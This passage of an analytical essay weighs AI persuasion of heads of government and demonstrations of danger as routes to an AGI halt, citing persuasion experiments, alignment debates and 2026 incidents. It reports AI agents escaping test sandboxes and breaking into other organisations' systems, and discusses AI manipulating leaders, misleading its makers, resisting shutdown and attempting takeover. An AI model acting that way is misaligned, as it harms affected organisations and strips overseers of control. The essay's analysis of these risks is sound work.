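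Yudkowsky worries that a strong persuader would have to model human psychology in tremendous detail. The systems in these experiments seem to have succeeded mostly by producing relevant material faster than a person can, which a weak AI can do without much danger. This helps defenders of persuasion argue that it is safe, but it also suggests that the effects will not grow without limit as models improve. On the 2025 trend, even a model with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones then available would gain only about 3.2 points. The trend could break if later systems persuade in a different way, and a system that could persuade every head of government would need to be far better than anything in these experiments.

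The 2025 study also found that more persuasive AI was often less accurate. The team checked 466,769 claims with an AI that could search the web, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, they rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Claims by GPT-4.5, a much larger model, were wrong about 13 percentage points more often than those of GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. The team estimated that a system combining every persuasive advantage they had found would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

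False claims did not seem to be persuasive in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that tries to state as many facts as it can gets more of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

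Accepting some errors in exchange for a larger persuasive effect looks like a bad choice for someone trying to save the world through an agreement among governments. Officials can have staff check the claims, and a rival who found that a third of them were wrong would have good reason to dismiss the rest.

### Getting people to act

Participants give up nothing when they change a rating, so the fourth experiment used money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The 18 human persuaders came from the firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

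Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The gap was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give and persuaded those who gave to give more.

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change their actions. The same researchers cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best were less effective at producing political action. Someone could leave a conversation more worried about AGI and still not write to a legislator. The money was also a windfall from the study, so nobody had to give up anything they already had, whereas a laboratory asked to stop would be giving up its business.

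### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the team contacted participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months, when participants decided what to do with a new £1.

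The 2025 study found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained after one month. Most other researchers have not measured whether effects last, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists studies that follow people over time among the things the field still needs.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories lasted much better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the first experiment, their belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic. Ten days and two months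 later, average belief had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, but probably not zero.

In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about its data, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected analysis gave results of the same direction and substantive size. On 29 September 2026 they published corrected files, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, which still showed the reduction of about 20% and its persistence after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students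 had reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding therefore looks sound, though some figures may be slightly off.

Shifts in moral views may also last for a while. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot that argued for judging actions by their consequences still held the shifted view two weeks later. A shift toward following moral rules partly faded, but people still favored rules more than they had at the start. The groups were small, with 64 people in the first comparison, and the follow-up was short.

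### One thousand conversations

Average changes in belief don't show how many people change sides. Based on the first experiment in Costello and colleagues' 2024 paper, if 1,000 people who believe a conspiracy theory talked to the AI about it, 274 would end up below the midpoint of the belief scale, meaning that they now thought the theory more likely false than true. If they talked to it about something neutral instead, 24 would. The conversation about the theory would therefore change the minds of about 250 people, and 726 would still not disbelieve the theory. As Science News reported in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, most people went on believing.

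If individuals' beliefs held steady, as the average did, about 250 would still have changed their minds after two months. A more cautious count assumes that the 14% of participants who did not answer the follow-up all went back to their old belief, which reduces the average effect from 16.8 points to 12.7. If the number of converts shrinks in the same proportion, about 190 remain.

If persuasion faded at the rate seen in the policy experiments, between 90 and 105 of the same 250 converts would be left after one month and about 35 after ten. These figures are rough because a fall in an average doesn't translate exactly into a number of people. The difference between 190 and 35 converts matters a great deal to anyone planning to rely on them.

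It is unclear why conspiracy beliefs and policy views behave so differently. One possible reason is that the conspiracy dialogues addressed the specific evidence each person had offered. Someone who learns that their best evidence is mistaken loses a reason to believe and may not look for another. Policy views are tied to parties and values, and the news keeps supplying arguments on both sides, so a person drifts back toward the position that fits their other views. The studies also differed in country, model and questions, any of which could contribute to the difference.

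Some opinions about AGI are claims about the world, such as "A superintelligence would probably kill us", and a chatbot could answer a listener's particular reasons for doubting them. Others are views on policy, such as "My country should sign a treaty that forbids building a superintelligence", which companies and politicians would keep arguing against. Informed people disagree about AGI, whereas an AI arguing against a conspiracy theory can draw on a large body of evidence.

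A shortage of settled evidence may be less of an obstacle to persuasion than it seems. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about events that had just happened, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Investigators still knew little, and the chatbot was told to admit when it lacked the information to reach a conclusion, but the researchers found that it could still weaken belief in the theories. A campaign about AGI would have to establish a frightening story, though, which is harder than casting doubt on a confident one.

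### Persuading people about AI risk

The closest test on AI risk involved a live event with no chatbot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University. Of those who knew little about the subject before the event, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1, which is what nine shifts upward and none downward would produce, so there were probably about fifteen newcomers. People who attend such an event are also unusually willing to hear about AI risk, and this audience already leaned toward taking it seriously. Still, the result suggests that ordinary arguments can persuade newcomers without AI.

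An AI persuasion campaign would face some people who had been warned about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that some participants read before talking with an AI that tried to change their views. The warning helped protect them, compared with participants who read nothing. A head of government would have far better protection than a written warning, including security officials whose job is to be suspicious of a foreign company's AI. Labeling a message as AI-written is weaker protection, since the 2026 Oxford team cites research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

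Opponents could also build their own persuaders. The 2026 team points out that the companies supplying the best AI might gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue. A laboratory that favoured a halt could refuse to let its models argue against one, giving the campaign some of the exclusive access it lacks when it rents chatbots. But Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anybody can download, and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions they tested. A company that opposed a halt could easily do the same.

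### Officials are a different audience

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation and had nothing to lose by changing a rating. An official deciding whether to halt AI development has to consider voters, allies and their own career, and is sometimes also committed to an ideology or bound by a promise to a company. Even a leader who was privately convinced might conclude that acting alone would only help a rival state.

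The AI's advantage may also be smaller with government officials. In the 2026 experiments, its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials know more than either group about the subjects they handle, and their staff know more still. The chat format also favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and did not let people type while they waited for a reply, so every human message was written on the spot. In government, an advocate can spend a month preparing a fifty-page briefing paper. If the AI beat the debaters because of its speed, it has a much smaller advantage over a well-prepared adviser.

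The researchers list other kinds of persuader they did not test, including negotiators, politicians, experienced salespeople, and people the audience already knows and trusts. The last group may matter most here, because a minister who hears an argument about AI from a scientific adviser of ten years has reasons to believe it that a stranger in a chat window, human or AI, can't provide.

A change of opinion may not need to last if the decision comes quickly. A legislature that votes within a week of hearing the case could act on an effect that would have faded by the following year, and another conversation might restore it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. But an enforced halt needs support for much longer than a vote does, and most of the effect on views about ordinary policy had faded after ten months.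 None of these experiments tracked whether changed opinions led to a change in a law or a government's position, so they can't show how many people, or which ones, an AI would have to convince to change a single country's policy.

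## An AI that could persuade any head of government: the objection that it is not a weak system

An AI campaign would be simpler if it had to convince only a handful of people. Suppose an AI talks privately with the leader of every country able to build AGI and persuades each one to order a halt. Suppose also that the leaders keep their word and inspectors enforce the orders, so the halt lasts and drastically improves the odds of a good outcome. Yudkowsky's arguments imply that an AI able to do this would not be weak enough to be safe.

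Much of the difficulty comes from having to persuade every leader. Yudkowsky expected five groups to catch up with the first, so suppose that six leaders have to agree. If the AI has a 90% chance of persuading each one, and they decide independently, all six agree 53% of the time. If the chance is 99%, all six agree 94% of the time. In the 2026 experiments against expert persuaders, the AI won over 48% of initial opponents. At that rate, all six leaders would agree about one time in eighty.

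Real leaders would watch one another, so some would agree more readily once a rival had, and a single refusal might make the rest withdraw. But the arithmetic gives a sense of how reliably the AI in the hypothetical would have to persuade people who have advisers, enemies and good reasons to be suspicious.

### Why the AI would have to understand people

Leaders would refuse for different reasons. One might think the danger is invented, another might believe in it but expect a rival to cheat, and another might owe their office to the companies that would have to stop. To persuade all of them, an AI would have to work out each leader's reason, partly from what the leader leaves out, and anticipate what advisers will say afterward.

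In his 2022 list of AGI's dangers, Yudkowsky described several kinds of AI that people would have to get right on the first attempt. One could build nanotechnology and get onto the internet without permission. Another is smart enough to treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them, authorised or not. The imagined persuader fits the second description, since it has an authorised channel to heads of government. On Yudkowsky's view, then, the conversations themselves are the dangerous activity.

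Yudkowsky ranked psychology above nanotechnology while answering a different proposal, Ngo's suggestion of an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would have to write AI code as well as model human psychology. Ngo asked why solving intellectual problems should be more dangerous than acting in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, and that the danger comes from having a powerful mind think about subjects where harmful strategies are easy to find.

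He expected that about 98% of any alignment method that worked in practice would consist of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it did not need. The makers of a persuasive AI cannot take this precaution, because the dangerous subject is people, and the AI has to think about people to persuade them.

Yudkowsky offered no measurement to support the ranking, which is open to doubt. Nanomachines could kill everyone directly, whereas a persuader has to act through people who might notice what is happening. But an AI that understands its makers well enough could also mislead them about its goals and other abilities, and they would lose their best chance of noticing a mistake. This seems a good reason to rank persuasion at least near nanotechnology.

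The dialogue also gives three reasons why it is more dangerous to have an AI do scientific work than prove theorems. People have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments. Neither man applied these reasons to persuasion, but all three apply. The leader judges the result, the AI forms hypotheses about the leader, and each remark is a small experiment that helps the AI decide what to try next.

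Training the AI would be difficult too. AI systems usually learn hard skills through many attempts, and Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. The same is true of persuading a handful of heads of government. The AI would have to practise on other people or on simulations, then succeed with the real leaders almost at once. Its good behaviour would also have to carry over to a situation where nobody had been able to test it.

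Practice might also teach the AI to manipulate people. If its makers reward it whenever a listener agrees, they reward whatever produces agreement. Yudkowsky warned that people who rate an AI's answers make predictable errors, and that an AI trained on their ratings learns those errors along with what the raters want. This is a flaw in an ordinary assistant, but it might be the most effective part of a persuader's training, because a manipulator can exploit listeners' predictable errors.

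Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that current methods are nowhere near meeting even this standard.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky argues that the makers can't build an AI that is able to persuade leaders to halt AGI but unable to persuade them of anything else. He compares this to training a system to drive red cars. The system can't become very good at that while lacking the basic ability to drive blue cars, because the patterns it learns for one colour will also work for the other. At most, the makers can try to build a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to.

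He connected this to an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate training for many subjects. Yudkowsky had replied that humans have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, yet they can design cars. He thought GPT-3, which picked up a wide range of skills from predicting text, showed that abilities generalise even more than he had claimed.

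If the AI's skill is finding the words that make a particular person say yes, what it asks for hardly matters. An AI that could persuade a head of government to halt AGI projects could then also persuade them to give its developer a monopoly, strike a rival country first, or stop anyone from switching the AI off. Something similar already holds for mild persuasion. In the experiment on moral views, chatbots moved people in opposite directions, depending on what the researchers had told them to argue.

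Refusal is then the only safeguard. Makers who depend on it have to be confident that an AI with power over every government will not want to use that power for anything else, which is the alignment problem they hoped to avoid by choosing a weak system. The AI also has to accept being switched off, because a halt on dangerous AI would surely cover the persuader itself. It would have to argue sincerely for an agreement under which its makers shut it down. Yudkowsky thinks accepting shutdown goes against the way goal-directed minds work, because an AI cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, once it is switched off. He says MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown.

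The analogy is weak, however, because red and blue cars differ only in paint, whereas arguments for different conclusions draw on different evidence. A barrister who can win any case by reading the jurors resembles Yudkowsky's driver, but one who wins by presenting strong evidence clearly will do much worse when the evidence is on the other side. How far the ability to persuade generalises therefore depends on what it consists of.

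### The dilemma

An AI that could persuade any head of government could control what the most powerful people in the world do, so it is not weak in any useful sense. If the AI were weak, at least one of the six leaders it had to win over would probably resist. People turned to persuasion because it sounded gentler than melting the world's GPUs, but an AI that persuasive may need more careful alignment than one that melts GPUs.

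This is a strong argument against an AI that can persuade any leader of anything. It is less conclusive against persuasion as such, because leaders who are able to resist may still be persuaded. A minister is free to ignore engineers who warn that a bridge is about to collapse, but will usually close it when they show the cracks. The engineers have no power over the minister, and succeed because they are right and the minister cares about the bridge. A safe persuader would have to work in the same way, so it would succeed only where the facts and the leaders' own interests were favourable enough.

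### Arguments that leaders can check

One reply to the objection is that an AI could persuade leaders using only true claims that their own staff can verify, so the leaders would not have to trust it. It also would not have to understand each leader's mind in detail, since every government would get the same dossier.

Yudkowsky argues against this in his list. A pivotal act would depend on the AI knowing things that people don't, so people couldn't work out all the results of what it proposes. He concludes that no AGI output is both checkable by humans and able to save the world once checked.

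But checking is often far easier than discovering. A mathematician can follow a proof they would never have found. An official who receives a dossier on AGI also has a narrower job than Yudkowsky describes, because they have to decide whether its claims are true, not foresee everything a nanomachine might do. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would drop other research and work on that, but he knew of no such theorem.

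The case for halting AGI can't be proved like a theorem. Officials can check how many advanced chips a rival owns, but much of what they would want to know depends on forecasts about a mind that doesn't exist yet. They can't check those forecasts, so they would have to give some weight to the persuading AI's word.

True claims can also mislead. An AI could tell a leader about every accident in their country's laboratories and leave out the signs that a rival was preparing to cheat. Each statement would pass a fact-check, but the leader would still have agreed under a false impression. Staff would need to look for omissions, which is harder than verifying the claims the AI made.

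The makers could test in advance whether the AI's persuasiveness depends on its being right. They could have it try to convince experienced officials, who have staff and several weeks to respond, of conclusions the makers know to be false. If it were as persuasive as when it argued for true conclusions, its success would not depend on being right, and nobody should let it talk to a head of government. If it were far less persuasive, the officials could still resist false arguments. The experiments with the public give mixed hints about the likely result, since inventing facts did not make a model more persuasive, but false claims hardly made participants more suspicious.

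Yudkowsky would probably distrust even a good result, because he thinks people understand their own minds poorly. He compared a superintelligence's methods to an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study the design and still not see why the air comes out cold. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that minds have weaknesses their owners can't see, and a strong enough AI might exploit others that nobody has discovered. A transcript of the conversation might then look ordinary. This worry is fair for an AI far beyond human ability, because it is hard to test for weaknesses nobody knows about. There is little reason to expect such tricks from an AI that reasons about as well as a good policy analyst.

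### A narrow persuader with shallow skill

Another reply is that the AI would need unusual skill, but the skill could be shallow. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility in mathematics. He thought that if a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous and difficult claim in number theory, would immediately save the world, people might get one from a system that had memorised a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns by playing against itself. The system would use this memory and a long search to make up for its lack of deep understanding. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

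A persuader of the same kind would have learned from millions of conversations which replies tend to follow which objections, without understanding any one person deeply. Current systems, which persuade mostly by volume, are somewhat like this.

It would be difficult to show that the skill was shallow. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky described the natural test, which is to give the system an example slightly outside its training data and watch it fail. Heads of government are well outside the training data, because there are almost no recorded conversations in which a president abandoned a national programme, and no persuader could practise on thousands of presidents. A persuader that failed on examples slightly outside its training data would therefore probably fail with the leaders as well. If it succeeded with them, its skill would have generalised, which the test was supposed to rule out.

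A system can also practise mathematics on its own without knowing anything about people, because a computer can check each attempted proof. To practise persuasion on its own, it would need simulated leaders who closely resembled the real ones. Its makers would then have built the detailed model of human psychology they were trying to avoid.

Ngo proposed a different sort of limited AI, one that reasons well for a few hours or days and then loses track of what it is doing, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Such a persuader could hold one meeting but could not run a secret campaign for months. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, though he didn't think such precautions together made the problem safe. He mentioned a language model whose designers trained it on spans of about 380 tokens (chunks of text roughly a word long) and then found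 that it worked on about 4,000, so a limit like this can fail unnoticed. Even a limit that worked would rule out much ordinary diplomacy, which takes months.

### How receptive the leaders already are

How persuasive the AI must be depends on how willing leaders already are to order a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has a 10% chance of ordering one. Raising that to 90% means improving the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Starting from 40%, the factor is 13.5, and from 70% it is about four. If leaders become more willing over a decade, an AI that would have needed something close to mind control at the start might need only a good briefing by the end.

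Persuading receptive leaders can make a large difference when several of them must all agree, even if each would probably agree without the AI. If each of six leaders has a 70% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, all six agree about 12% of the time. If the AI raises each leader's chance to 95%, all six agree about 74% of the time. The AI changes each leader's chance only modestly, but the combined effect is large enough to count as a pivotal act.

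So there is a middle range where the AI would be neither irresistible nor redundant, but nobody knows how wide it is or whether leaders are in it. Even 95% would be a very high success rate for a conversation, and the experiments don't suggest that a weak AI could reach it with officials. Still, the dilemma assumed that leaders would refuse unless something overpowered them, which may not be true when someone uses the AI.

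A leader who is fully convinced of the danger may also refuse to stop because a rival might carry on. Better arguments about AGI won't help with that, though an AI might help by drafting terms that both sides could inspect. In the discussion of Critch's posts, one commenter complained that the notion of a pivotal act tries to turn a political problem into a technological one, since "do not build AGIs" is a rule about what people may do. This complaint applies less to persuasion than to GPU-melting, provided that the leaders still do the politics. It would apply most strongly to an AI that simply made them agree.

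### Working through human advocates

The AI could also help the people who already talk to leaders, without talking to leaders itself. Scientists, diplomats and campaigners would use it to find evidence, anticipate objections and prepare briefings, and then make the case in their own words. This resembles the kind of process Critch recommended in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

Yudkowsky doubts that a human in the middle makes much difference. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he told Ngo, having people read the DNA sequences and retype them into an email is no safer than letting the AI send them directly to the laboratory, because the people don't understand what they are passing on.

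Advocates normally understand the material they use. A scientist who reads a draft briefing can reject a poor argument and ask a colleague about a suspicious claim. The retyping example therefore applies only when the AI's material works for reasons the advocate can't see. But an AI that capable could also persuade the advocates themselves before they ever spoke to a minister, because training it to produce material they approve of teaches it to win their approval.

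When the dialogue turned to an AI that only writes plans for humans, Ngo suggested training it so that only the broad details of a plan get through. He wanted to separate the part of a plan that cooperates with whoever carries it out from the part that works against them. A version for advocates would give them an outline of the evidence and leave all the wording to them. This would remove most of the influence of a manipulator that depends on exact phrasing, while barely limiting an honest assistant.

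This is probably the safest way to use AI for persuasion, and it may also be the weakest. Practising with the AI barely helped the championship debaters. But they were arguing live, and advocates with weeks to prepare could use much more of what the AI produces.

### What the experiments imply for the objection

The AI models that beat the expert persuaders have not taken over the world, so a simple version of the objection, that any AI more persuasive than the best humans must already be too dangerous to run, looks false.

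Yudkowsky's version of the objection still holds. It concerns an AI that can treat people as machines, and a modest shift in ratings that mostly faded falls far short of that ability. The models' good behaviour in these conversations is also weak evidence about what they could do, since nobody asked them to win over their own developers.

The experiments weaken the objection's claim that persuasion requires deep knowledge of people, because the models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Extending this result to heads of government would be a mistake, because supplying more information works on people who have little of it. Leaders who already have plenty might be persuaded only by an AI that knew them well.

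### Propaganda that avoids a fight

Persuasion as an alternative to force came up in the comments on Critch's earlier post. One commenter asked what a successful AGI team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs, when every government would be its enemy. The team would need an AI able to defeat all the world's militaries, and would then have to become the government or persuade existing governments to go along.

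Another commenter answered that military power isn't strictly necessary and suggested "AGI-driven propaganda" as one example. The commenter said the examples weren't intended to be very good or realistic and only illustrated the range of possibilities.

The first commenter was not persuaded, and replied that any act that deserved to be called pivotal, including the propaganda plan, would require the AI team to become an AGI-powered world government. This is a political version of the objection that such an AI is not a weak system. The propaganda plan would avoid the objection only if the audience could still say no.

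Participants in the same discussion also debated consent. One compared pivotal acts to ending research on dangerous viruses by releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban the research. A defender of pivotal acts preferred to imagine a virus that gives everyone immunity to other viruses, and thought that anyone who could release it obviously should. Irresistible propaganda is much closer to the first virus, because it achieves a good result by changing what people want without giving them reasons. Someone who would release the immunity virus, which at least leaves people's opinions alone, could still object to irresistible propaganda.

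Defence officials already fear this kind of AI, so building it could anger governments. *AI 2027*, a speculative scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes defence officials worrying about AI that could undermine nuclear deterrence, launch cyberattacks that leave an opponent defenceless, or run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, which quotes the passage, is sceptical of this kind of speculation but says that the defence community widely shares the fears. Officials with these fears would keep their leader away from a foreign AI of this kind, and might attack the data centre that ran it.

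### A rival's persuader

Even if the AI persuaded all six leaders, someone else's AI could try to change their minds the following week. A state that regretted signing would have reason to attempt this, and cheap AI persuaders already exist for use on the public. In a published conversation between the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026), Pierre said that propagandists no longer need large numbers of people to run troll farms, because chatbots can do the work cheaply and far more effectively.

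The halt would give its defenders some protection. If the first persuader was the strongest AI when the leaders signed, and the halt prevented anyone from building a stronger one, rivals would have only weaker systems. But a hidden project could still catch up. The defenders might then want to keep their own persuader running, to win back any leader whose mind a rival system had changed. If they did, the system that the halt was supposed to make unnecessary would become a permanent part of government.

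How easily a rival could reverse a leader's agreement depends on how the first AI won it. A leader who agreed because an AI exploited a psychological weakness has no reasons that would help them resist another AI exploiting a different one. A leader who agreed after their own staff spent a month checking the evidence can have new claims checked the same way. They can still change their mind, and should if the new evidence is good enough.

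## Showing the danger instead of arguing for it: the AI agent incidents of 2026

Officials can't check an AI's forecasts about a mind that nobody has built, but they can watch what an existing AI does. If a system breaks out of its test environment, officials don't have to trust its arguments, and it doesn't have to understand the officials. Demonstrating a dangerous capability or behaviour therefore avoids much of the trouble with using an AI to persuade heads of government. It also gives the AI a job that people can't do alone, because showing what an AI will do requires running one.

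### Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act

In June 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list of dangers in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calling the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk from unaligned AI. They can also use up "free energy", meaning opportunities that an unaligned AI could exploit to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive. He thought the search for a single decisive act gave people unrealistic ideas about the future and about what AI laboratories should do.

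Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had misjudged the politics. Like Critch, he thought that a laboratory able to restrict the world's computers by force would alarm everyone else, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought that choosing this route over ordinary policy influence required extreme confidence about how governments work, and he doubted that Yudkowsky knew enough to justify it. He granted that a policy restricting AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but thought it much more likely than the overall chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

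Demonstrations can help only if dangerous abilities become visible before they become overwhelming. Christiano expected that they would, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things. A system that hid its abilities would score badly, and further training would change it. He therefore expected that before any AI could build nanotechnology, another would have publicly done something slightly less impressive. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities and waits. If he is right, the first convincing demonstration might come too late to help.

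Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that there may be no "fire alarm", an event that convinces everyone of the danger before AI systems pose a serious risk every year. Even if everyone were convinced, he thought there was a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had been undecided about whether humanity would rise to a new problem with very large stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident. He presented demonstrations as one of several things that could help, so anyone who calls a demonstration a pivotal act is claiming more than he did.

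### From a demonstration to a halt

Critch had made a similar argument earlier in 2022, in his post criticising pivotal act intentions. He was answering people who thought the first laboratory to build AGI would have to shut down all the others itself. He wrote that the laboratory will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before that point. It can show them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

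John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked how exactly this would lead governments to work together to stop dangerous AI. He compared it with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. The world has not banned this research, despite frightening results and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Wentworth considered it a much easier case than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody expects to make a fortune from engineered viruses, whereas the worst problems with AI are hard to notice and the economic incentives are enormous.

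To answer him, a defender of demonstrations would need roughly this sequence:

1. An AI does something alarming that officials can see and understand.
2. The officials conclude that the danger applies to their own country's systems as well as to other people's.
3. They decide that they would rather have everyone stop than be ahead.
4. They come to believe that their rivals would stop too.
5. They order a halt and enforce it.

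Critch explains how the sequence might begin. But officials have understood the danger of gain-of-function research for years, and some governments still fund it, so seeing a danger evidently doesn't guarantee the later decisions.

Several people objected to the comparison in a later LessWrong discussion. One pointed out that the United States had begun a costly and unprecedented policy of denying AI chips to China, and said they knew of no measure on that scale against gain-of-function research. Governments evidently take AI more seriously, but this policy restricts a rival, whereas Wentworth had asked about a joint halt.

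Another reply was that governments respond to threats against themselves. On this view, COVID-19 was terrible for people but mostly made governments stronger, so officials may fear engineered viruses less than the public does. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would show them a direct threat to the state. Someone else answered that the pandemic had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do far worse, which would mean states had good reason to act on viruses and still didn't.

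Another objection was that gain-of-function research is only one case, and a confident forecast should rest on many, including cases where governments did reduce a risk. About a year after his comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for it, because the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping AI work, although he still didn't expect a ban.

### Frightening governments into building their own

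One LessWrong commenter imagined a far more dramatic demonstration, in which a capable and obviously misaligned AI tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing between tens of thousands and millions of people. The major powers are so horrified that they ban further AI development and threaten military force against any country that breaks the ban. The commenter called this an incredibly dumb idea, since the AI might succeed, and offered it only to show that someone can achieve a pivotal act simply by durably changing a great many people's minds.

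The post's author replied that governments that had witnessed an attempted takeover would probably try to develop AGI themselves. They might do so even if they understood the risks, because they would suspect others of rushing and trust themselves to do a better job. The author put the chance of the hoped-for ban at much less than 50%, and probably below 10%. The author also suggested that people come to believe in such plans by imagining what they would do in the position of, say, China's government, and assuming that the real government would do the same.

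In another of the commenter's scenarios, a partly aligned superintelligence decides that creating it was a reckless gamble. It manipulates the major governments into banning AI research, publishes proof that it could have done far worse, and shuts itself down. This superintelligence would have all the dangerous abilities that Yudkowsky fears. But the proof is a useful addition because it is meant to stop governments from changing their minds after the superintelligence is gone.

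The same exchange produced a safer version, close to what Christiano had in mind. Researchers could ask an AI for rigorous evidence of how AI systems go wrong, such as an experiment in which ordinary training reliably produces the behaviour that Yudkowsky predicts. If half the reported failures turned out not to matter in practice, people would have been too careful, whereas a mistaken proof that a system is safe could kill everyone. Checking that something fails is also easier than checking that it can't fail, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment.

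Another drawback of demonstrating raw ability is that it shows rivals what is possible. If a group reveals that it has built something extraordinary, anyone who knows its research learns which approach worked. As another commenter noted, outsiders could also narrow the possibilities greatly if only five or ten groups were far enough along to have done it.

### What the agents did

In early July 2026, the essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* listed reasons why policymakers were not more worried about AI, including that nothing had yet happened that the public could recognise as a sign of catastrophic risk. Its author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, and warned readers to discount the argument for that reason. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI. That number had doubled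 roughly every five and a half months since early 2023, but only about three members were pushing for safety even when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

Later that month, news emerged that OpenAI models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had removed the usual safety guardrails because it expected the models to stay inside. In September, an OpenAI agent being trained in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access got online and reached another company's chatbot. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had taken unapproved actions on other organisations' systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over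 security concerns* reported that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

AI agents had already gotten into places where their makers did not want them, so nobody had to argue that this could happen. Business Standard credits these incidents and stark warnings from within the industry with moving the safety debate into the mainstream.

But people could reasonably disagree about what the incidents showed. Someone worried about AGI sees systems doing harm that their makers did not intend and could not prevent, while a sceptic sees companies that switched off the guardrails and built leaky test environments, problems for better engineering to solve. The sceptic's reading fits how officials already think. The think tank searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "cyber" in 518 of them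 and "takeover" in one. Officials can easily treat a break-in by an AI agent as one more cyber incident. Christiano complained in 2022 that people reduce the risk of an AI coup to more boring stories that fit what they already believe.

### What employees and laboratories did

The US government had already acted on worrying AI capabilities by the end of July. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. This is good evidence that officials can move quickly when they see a dangerous capability. But they controlled who could use finished models, and later restored access to Anthropic's. Both companies could keep developing new ones.

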